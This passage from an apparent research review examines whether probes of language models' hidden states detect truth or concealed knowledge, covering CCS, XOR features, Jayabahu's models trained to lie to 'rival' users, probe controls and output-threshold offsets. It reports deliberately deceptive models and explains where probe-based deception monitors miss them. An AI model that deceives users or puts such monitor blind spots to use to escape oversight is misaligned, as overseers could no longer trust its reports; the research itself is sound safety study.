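The probes may not have found Alice's opinion either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the version with a stated opinion, the same results would appear if the probe detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice or each occurred once. So these experiments show that the probes don't reliably detect truth, but they leave open whether the probes detect a simulated character's beliefs.

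In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature, but told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally. This made the unsupervised methods more accurate on questions about common misconceptions. They argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be sensitive to such an instruction. I think this doesn't quite follow, at least for the probe, because the instruction may have changed what the model worked out as it read the question. Burns and colleagues had already warned that CCS requires the model to be actively evaluating whether the statement is true.

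### The argument over how the word was found

The planted-word result puzzled some readers, because a simple detector of "Shed" would do badly on the CCS loss. It would give both statements in a pair the same score, but the first term of the loss requires the two scores to add up to 1. To satisfy the loss, a detector that uses the planted word has to combine it with the answer.

| End of the text | Simple "Shed" detector | Combined detector |
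|---|---|---|
| positive, Shed | 1 | 1 |
| negative, Shed | 1 | 0 |
| positive, Banana | 0 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | 0 | 1 |

The simple detector has a loss of at least 1 on every pair, and the combined one has a loss of 0. The combined score is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of "Shed" and "negative" is present. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from one direction for the planted word and another for the answer, so it could only read this score if the model's hidden states contained a separate direction for the combination. Normalisation would not remove that direction, because the combined score has the same average among the "positive" texts as among the "negative" ones.

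Samuel Marks, Tegmark's co-author, found it very hard to believe that a model would represent such a useless combination. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, thought that models did. Marks ran experiments and reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right, because linear probes could detect XORs of features even where the model had no obvious use for them.

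It is less clear why the combinations are there. One suggestion in the discussion is that a model records each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Another is that the model computes many combinations early on because it doesn't yet have the information to select the ones it will need. Shah expects the combinations to be usually fainter than the features they combine, which is compatible with both explanations.

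Features that combine the answer with some property of the question are hard to remove, because the truth of a statement in a contrast pair is itself such a combination, an XOR. "This review is positive" is true of a good review and false of a bad one, and "this review is negative" is the reverse. A normalisation that removed every such combination would also remove the truth feature that CCS is meant to find.

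According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns defends CCS by accepting that several features may satisfy the loss but expecting there to be few, so that researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and that all of these beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

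Marks takes a middle position. He thinks features like "true according to Alice" might be manageable but arbitrary combinations of features would not be, so he would feel better about CCS if the XOR directions turned out not to mislead probes in practice. Shah replies that he likes both linear probes and contrast pairs but would almost always use them with labels, because he sees no strong reason to expect the unsupervised methods to work better.

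I find Shah's point hard to rebut. In Burns and colleagues' results, a method that just takes the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired states scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if they were independent. Most of the accuracy seems to have come from the contrast pairs, and very little from the logical constraint. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, identifies the faulty assumption that knowledge will be the most salient feature left once normalisation has removed the difference between "yes" and "no".

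### Supervised truth directions

With labels, researchers can choose training data in which truth does not coincide with the features that usually accompany it. Marks and Tegmark did this with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with negated or reversed versions. A probe that has to classify both plain and negated statements cannot rely on a feature that agrees with truth in the former and disagrees with it in the latter. Training on both improved transfer to other datasets.

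In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on sentences comparing two numbers identified correct Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Number comparisons and vocabulary have little in common on the surface, so this is fairly good evidence for a general feature related to truth. It seems to conflict with the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues reported, but they probed answers that the models had written to much harder questions. Marks and Tegmark chose clear, uncontroversial statements and gave them to the model to read.

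Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely text, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

They then shifted the hidden states along each probe's direction to see whether the model would call false statements true and true ones false. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a change as large as the normal difference between true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the direction between the average true state and the average false state scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. The direction from logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52. The two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the statements used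 in this experiment, so accuracy did not show which direction had more effect on the model's answers.

The fact that a direction can be used to change the model's answers doesn't prove that it represents truth either. The direction between average likely and average unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although the probe built from it was poor at judging truth. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the direction changed answers because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements they used for the test.

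Their main caveat is that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". For concealment, this distinction matters most. It is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' vault example. A probe that reads what people commonly believe would pass every test that uses statements everyone agrees on, but would fail where the model had worked out something that people had not.

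### When "true" and "expected" are the same label

To catch a deceptive model, people often train a probe on cases where the model answers honestly, then apply it where the model might not. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows that the honest cases do not determine what the probe's score means. The paper responds to reports of truth probes that score below chance on deceptive models, including averages of about 0.37. Jayabahu does not claim to explain those particular results, but shows that such a score does not establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

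The experiments use a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, according to a code that changes at random from trial to trial, so that no letter always means the same thing. With a code in which L stands for 0 and K for 1, the possibilities are:

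| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |

In the ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe on these trials to predict the truth is therefore the same calculation as training it to predict the prescribed answer, with the same inputs, labels and resulting weights. The training data provide no reason to call the result a truth probe rather than a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

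In the rival rows, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair of trials into an incorrectly ordered one. For a probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials, this gives:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

On rivals, a probe's score for truth and its score for the prescribed answer always sum to one, because the sum depends on the labels alone. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

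Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial and truthfully on almost every ally trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. In four other training runs that produced reliable deceivers, across three model families, the ally-trained probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056 and the mixed probe scored 1.000.

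A score of 0.006, where guessing would give 0.5, is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse. This is possible only if the hidden states contain a feature closely related to the bit, so a very bad score does not show that the truth is gone.

This model also fits the earlier definition of concealment, since it can state the bit, as it does to allies, and it tells rivals the opposite because of what the bit is. But a monitor that looked for conflicts between the ally-trained probe and the output would tend to miss this, because the probe's ranking follows the false answers. In the Alice experiments, the same kind of monitor would have raised false alarms.

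The ambiguity does not guarantee that a probe will reverse. Two of the reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on these models. The labels allow two interpretations, and something else about the model determines which fits better.

### How far the result goes

Unlike the ally-trained probe, the mixed probe was trained on labelled rival trials. It also had about twice as many examples, roughly 700 against 350. Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal amounts of data, so the experiment shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

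A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may just be reading a copy of the input that the model carries forward. To test this, Jayabahu built a version where the model must work out the bit, for example by comparing the number of items in two queues under a rule that changes direction between trials. In Gemma, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and only later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied word. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the headline result has not been reproduced when the prompt doesn't state the truth, which is the situation a real monitor would face.

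A score of 1.000 also does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. When Jayabahu shifted the deceptive Gemma model's hidden states along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful in the conditions tested.

### Comparing probes across prompts

Researchers who compare several prompts or models often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama 3.1 8B, without training the model further, using 15 system prompts that told it in different words to deceive rivals. For 14 of the prompts, new probes trained on ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for truth on rival trials. A reader could conclude from these scores that certain wordings remove the truth from the hidden states.

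Jayabahu then took a single probe, trained on the remaining prompt, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the newly trained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, so the difference came from the probes, not the model. Both had classified every held-out ally example correctly. A perfect score on honest examples therefore did not show whether a probe would track the truth or its opposite under deception.

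Keeping one probe fixed doesn't always work. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on stated bits to bits that Gemma had to infer, they scored as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000. A fixed probe can fail because the model represents the answer differently in the new task. Training a new probe avoids this, but that probe can fail by learning a different feature, so it makes sense to report results from both.

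A probe's results also depend on the layer it reads. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer and Jayabahu plotted every layer, an ally-trained probe at some earlier layer ranked the rival trials perfectly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) similarly found that probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer in contexts where the model had learned to give wrong ones. Middle layers may therefore be better to probe when the only labelled examples are honest ones. This is likely to be the usual situation, because mixed training requires examples of deception that somebody has caught and labelled.

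## Answers supplied by the probe or by the text

A probe can also identify the right answer by computing it. When a model processes "327 + 471 =", its hidden states encode both numbers. If a classifier trained on those states predicts that the sum starts with 7, it may have decoded a result that the model calculated, or it may have added the two numbers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input.

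The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are correct. If the wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. In both cases, the model may never have had the answer it appears to be hiding.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. To find out how much the probes could learn by themselves, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb every time. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which label. They then define:

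selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Training on fewer examples also made it more selective on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

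Selectivity is a test for memorising, but a probe can be misleading in other ways. A probe that had learned to add would do well on real sums and badly on random labels, which follow no rule. Its selectivity would be high even if it took only the two numbers from the model. A probe that detects what people commonly believe, instead of what is true, would also have high selectivity for the same reason.

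Low selectivity does not prove that the information is missing, either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nobody can tell in such cases whether the probe used the relevant structure or something spurious.

Some researchers also dispute the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task is a poor match for real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper also questions the assumption that random labels guarantee that the hidden states contain nothing useful for the control task, since those states contain the identity of the word.

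A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state out of a model's written reasoning will lead to a successful answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

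### How much work the probe has to do

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has both the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them have the same probe, then sending a label costs:

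bits = −log₂ p(label | hidden state)

A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs about 3.3. But the receiver doesn't start with the probe, so the total has to include the cost of conveying it. One way is to send the weights:

description length = bits for the probe's weights + bits for the labels, given the probe

The other way, called online coding, avoids sending any weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without help, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

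description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The more examples a probe needs to learn the task, the longer the total.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones. The online description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for real labels and 515 for random ones. On the layer below, which holds word vectors that ignore context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was still shorter for real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302.

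The measure also helps with a second baseline, a network that has not learned the task. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes labelled 95.7% of words correctly using this network and 97.8% using the trained one, but the online description length was 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one. From accuracy alone, one would have attributed most of the trained network's result to features that a largely random network also provides.

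A long description suggests that the probe supplied much of the answer. A short one is less informative, because the easiest thing for the probe to learn may be a clue in the text. A planted word like "Shed" would have a very short description if it happened to match the labels. No specific number of bits separates answers supplied by the probe from answers supplied by the model, so the measure is only useful for comparisons.

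### Why a linear probe can still calculate

Many researchers use only linear probes because they think a linear probe is too simple to solve the problem itself. This is a sensible precaution, and Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective kind for word labels. But their linear probes still learned 71.2% of the random labels, and some calculations are linear, so a linear probe can do them itself.

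Suppose that a hidden state h contains two numbers, a and b, and that each has its own direction, so that u·h = a and v·h = b. Then:

(u + v)·h = u·h + v·h = a + b

If linear probes with weights u and v read out the values a and b, a probe with weights u + v outputs their sum even if the model never added them. A linear probe can also compute some logical combinations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then a + b is above 1.5 only when both are 1, and above 0.5 only when at least one is. An exclusive-or can't be computed from a and b this way, but a linear probe may find one already represented among the directions that Marks detected.

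Restricting the probe may also make it miss information that the model has. On a harder task, finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 89.0% and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The extra accuracy might come from information in a more complicated form or from the larger probe's own learning, and we can't tell which from these scores. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

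### Reading a sum or adding the numbers

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a case where the probe could easily be computing the answer itself. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 additions wrong, and all but one of these errors had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers therefore concentrated on that digit, which is also the first one the model writes.

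They selected 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers, then trained probes on 70% of them and tested the probes on the rest. The probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model answers. One set of probes had to predict the digit the model would write, and another the correct digit.

Earlier work suggested that models arrange digits in a circle, so Sun and colleagues included a probe designed for that shape. It has two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, which project the hidden state h onto a plane, and it converts the resulting angle into a digit:

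θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

This circular probe did about as well as logistic regression and a small neural network. In the last few layers, all three predicted the digit the model gave about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that had to place the digits along a straight line failed at every layer, so someone who tried only that probe might have concluded that the model didn't encode the answer.

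Sun and colleagues do not report how often the probes found the correct digit on the model's errors alone, but the balance of the dataset allows a rough estimate. Even a probe that was perfect on the half the model got right would need about 80% accuracy on the other half to reach 90% overall. The probes must therefore often have recovered the correct digit when the model was about to get it wrong. However, they recovered only that digit, out of the eight possible in this dataset, and not the whole sum.

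The researchers then asked whether the probes were reading the result or calculating it. They trained small neural networks on layer 5, early in the model, and these identified each digit of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the correct result were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the two numbers could be decoded, but they reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers. The model's processing in between made the result easier to decode.

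This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which the probe does all the arithmetic. The small training set is further evidence, because 560 examples are not many for learning three-digit addition. But the test doesn't rule out the possibility that the later layers rearrange the two numbers into a form that is easier to add, or work out part of the sum, and the probe does the last step.

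Sun and colleagues say the evidence does not fully justify claiming that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer. They find it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, and that the model may fail to turn that information into the right output.

That is very different from a model that has the right sum but writes another. In a further experiment, the researchers used a probe to flag suspect steps in the model's solutions to word problems, then asked the model to redo each flagged step, telling it that the step looked wrong. The most successful prompts corrected only 11.8% of the 178 real errors that the probe flagged. The wrong answer was still in the model's context, which may have made it harder to change, but the result gives little support to the idea that the model already had the right answer and would give it if asked.

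### Clues in the wording

A probe is less able to calculate the answer to a factual question, such as who wrote a novel, but it can more easily use clues in the text. One check is to train another classifier on surface features of the answer, such as its length, and see how much of the probe's score it can match. When Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers without hidden states, the classifiers did no better than guessing. Another check is to ask about events after the model's training ended, which gave mixed results in *LUMOS*.

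When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text can supply the answer more directly. A probe may find a candidate answer in the hidden states because the model is about to write it, whether or not it will be the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* compares probes for the upcoming candidate with probes for the final answer. At the selected positions in two sets of reasoning tasks, the probes identified the upcoming candidate much more accurately than the final answer. The reverse was true in a setting with Qwen3-8B, but the paper argues that even there, decoding the final answer doesn't show when the model committed to it. If a model mentions, considers and rejects the correct answer, a probe's result on the earlier text could therefore be mistaken for evidence of concealment.

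### Another model's activations

Orgad and colleagues' probes could predict a model's errors before it had written anything. But the probes may have been detecting obscure questions, which are harder for most models, rather than something specific to that model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes on the wrong model. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for instance, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states for the question and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same question. They define the premium gap as the advantage of the model's own states:

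premium gap = AUROC using the model's own states − AUROC using the best other model's states

If the gap is zero, another model's activations predict the model's success as well as its own do, so the probe has found no private knowledge. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, there was no gap on the mathematics problems for any of the models, and none on the factual questions for two of them.

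Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's states that detects whether Gemma will succeed therefore also predicts fairly well whether Llama will. To remove this effect, they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

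On these questions, a statistically significant gap appeared in all nine combinations of a model and a factual dataset, but there was still none in mathematics. The factual gap was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's own retrieval of facts.

The advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the room for improvement, not 5 points of accuracy:

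share of room closed = premium gap / (1 − AUROC using the best other model's states)

A later comparison added the larger Qwen3-32B as a competitor. Averaged over layers, Gemma's gap on a trivia dataset was 0.034 and its share was 6.8%, which together imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Gemma's own states therefore beat the alternatives, but were only slightly better than guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average raised the gap to 0.081. With Qwen3-32B included, seven of the original nine factual gaps remained significant in the layer average.

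The disagreement test may also exaggerate the gap. On these questions the other model is wrong whenever the target is right, so anything an outside probe has learned about the other model's own success lowers its score. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions can't explain the gap, because they would hurt every probe equally, and the outside probes were hurt more. The outside probes' disadvantage on these questions could account for part of that extra loss. But the disadvantage exists only if the other model's states contain some information specific to that model, so it affects the size of the gap more than its existence.

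Much of the remaining signal seems to come from how familiar the subject is. When the researchers gave the model only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

All these probes predict whether the model will answer correctly, not what the correct answer is. A zero gap also doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge in question, since two models may both have learned that Paris is the capital of France, and either could conceal it. But if the gap is zero, a probe's success is not evidence that the model has information about its answer that only it could have.

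### What survives the controls

For facts, neither what the probe learned nor the wording easily explains all of the signal. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did better than their classifiers that didn't use hidden states, and the small premium gap suggests that some of what a model's states contain about its own success is specific to that model. For addition, the model's later layers contribute something towards the correct digit even when the model writes a different one.

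Neither signal is a complete answer. One would expect a model that tried to add and made a mistake to contain partial information about the sum, so finding that information does not favour concealment over an ordinary error. It remains unclear why the output did not reflect this information.

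## Correct answers lost at the last step before output

A model's output scores can rank the options correctly even when its stated answers are useless. The correct answer is then lost at the last step, when the program turns a score into a word. Researchers can test this explanation without access to the model's hidden states, which most other explanations of the mismatch require. Where this explanation holds, changing a single number fixes the answers.

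### How a good ranking produces bad answers

Each of the two answer tokens in a yes-or-no question has its own list of output weights. Multiplying each list by the final hidden state h gives the two logits, so the logit margin is:

m = w_yes·h − w_no·h = u·h, where u = w_yes − w_no

If the program picks the likelier of the two words, it answers YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below zero. Any information the hidden state contains about the question can therefore affect the answer only through the sign of m.

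Suppose a model judges six arguments and produces these invented margins:

| Argument | Margin | Stated answer | Margin minus 4.0 | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.2 | YES | 1.2 | YES |
| Valid | 4.9 | YES | 0.9 | YES |
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | 0.1 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.8 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | −0.9 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | −1.4 | NO |

The model outputs YES for all six arguments, which is correct for three. But every valid argument has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUROC is 1.0, and moving the threshold from 0 to 4.0 makes every answer correct. The offset is the distance of the average margin from zero, which is 3.95, or about 4.3 standard deviations.

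The model would also look confident in its mistakes, since even the lowest margin, 2.6, makes YES about 13 times as probable as NO. But the offset adds the same amount to every margin, whatever the right verdict is. It does not depend on whether the model has the answer, so it is not concealment by the definition given earlier. A probe that rated this argument invalid would still seem to show the model asserting something it had worked out to be false.

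Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate two parts of a judgment. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes one kind of case from the other, and the criterion is where the judge puts the cut-off. Cacioli argues in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) that common measures of a model's calibration mix the two.

### Early evidence from calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In 2023, Liu and colleagues attributed much of the advantage of probes over outputs to better calibration on uncertain answers. They sorted the disagreements between the two into three types:

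- Confabulation, where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception", where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity, where the probe and the output do better on different sets of questions.

They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). They also took a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities. A dash in the table means averaging did not improve on the probe.

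| Questions | Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. The gain from averaging the two on SciQ is also hard to explain if the probe reads the truth and the output distorts it, because the output would then have had nothing to add.

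Calibration can improve without any change in accuracy, as when every confidence drops from 95% to 70%. Accuracy changes only when answers cross the 50% line, as they do when the threshold moves. CREAK was the only dataset with a significant number of "deception" cases, and also the one where outputs were right only 50 to 51% of the time. A large offset would produce both results. Liu and colleagues did not try a different threshold, but they thought better prompts would probably change the pattern substantially, especially on CREAK.

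As in *Inside-Out*, only the probes had learned from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on questions paired with correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ.

### A model that said YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli tested the threshold directly in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a preprint from September 2026. They took 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out on 20 topics. They showed a model the premises with one candidate conclusion and asked it to reply YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were correct. The rest each changed the meaning of a correct one in a single way, usually by turning a positive statement negative or the reverse. The labels were therefore exact,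 and nobody had to grade free text.

A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to all 1,200. It also answered YES to 503 more wrong conclusions that the researchers had generated by fixed rules, and it still answered YES every time when they reversed the order of the two options. Its answers gave no sign that it could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The model's yes-no margin was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). A probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 on argument patterns it had not seen in training.

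To repair the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 argument patterns, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They also reached 81% by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

| | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
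| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, as reported | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The larger models' margins were already close to centred, so a fitted threshold added little to a forced choice. The 8B model scored low on free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

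Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how good the ranking was. The rankings changed much less. This is good evidence that wording mostly affected where the threshold fell rather than what the model computed.

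Adding worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. With four examples, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to about 82%. But the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, not the 1.0 that a pure shift would give, so the examples also changed how the model ranked the conclusions. Letting the model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

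The probe's score of 0.964 somewhat overstates how well the model checked the logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. Conclusions in which two things have swapped roles are a better test because the words stay the same. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was using the premises even though its answers did not show it.

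### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

For a model whose answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | Margin's ranking | Probe's ranking | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Good | Good | Moving the threshold |
| Misalignment | Near chance | Good | Reading the hidden states |
| Absence | Poor | Equally poor | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

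They also call misalignment "concealment", by which they mean only that the output direction u misses a signal that another direction picks up. This usage doesn't imply that the model has a motive, or that any process steers it away from the right answer because it is right.

Most results fall between these cases. In the 0.6B model, miscalibration was the main problem, but a probe advantage of 0.076 remained. At 8B, the advantage was 0.008, and its 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero. The remaining advantage is small but not meaningless. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right on 52 (63.4%). But the probe was right on 95.0% of all trials and the model on 93.2%, so the probe must have got about 30 trials wrong that the model got right. Treating every disagreement between them as a withheld answer would therefore have been wrong more than a third of the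 time.

Correcting the threshold also does not explain where the offset came from. Before any instruction training, the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time. This is evidence against the idea that the offset comes from training on people's preferences, which might teach models to be agreeable.

### Mazes and arbitrary letters

In the logic task, a probe could partly succeed by detecting odd conclusions. Villuri and colleagues ruled this out with a second task, in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves. The model has to state whether a proposed final position is right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

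The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no sign of the correct answer inside the model. This is reassuring about the method, because the probe found very little even with 1,600 trials to learn from.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. More than half of what the probe could detect above chance was missing from the margin, and moving the threshold would have recovered little of it. The probe's advantage of 0.118 was also larger than in the logic task. The conclusion from the logic task, that most of the signal reaches the output, therefore does not hold here. In a 1.7B model, the threshold again mattered more. The margin scored 0.799, and fitting a threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

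The researchers also replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, asking for "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the arguments almost perfectly in reverse. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but swapping the two letters would have corrected nearly all the errors. The same model judged the same arguments well with YES and NO, which suggests that it confused which letter meant what, although the letter answers alone might look like sabotage.

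### Offsets in other and larger models

Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They suggest that the offset disappears as models get larger, because it was large in their smallest model and nearly gone at 4 billion parameters. Other researchers' results make it doubtful that this holds in general.

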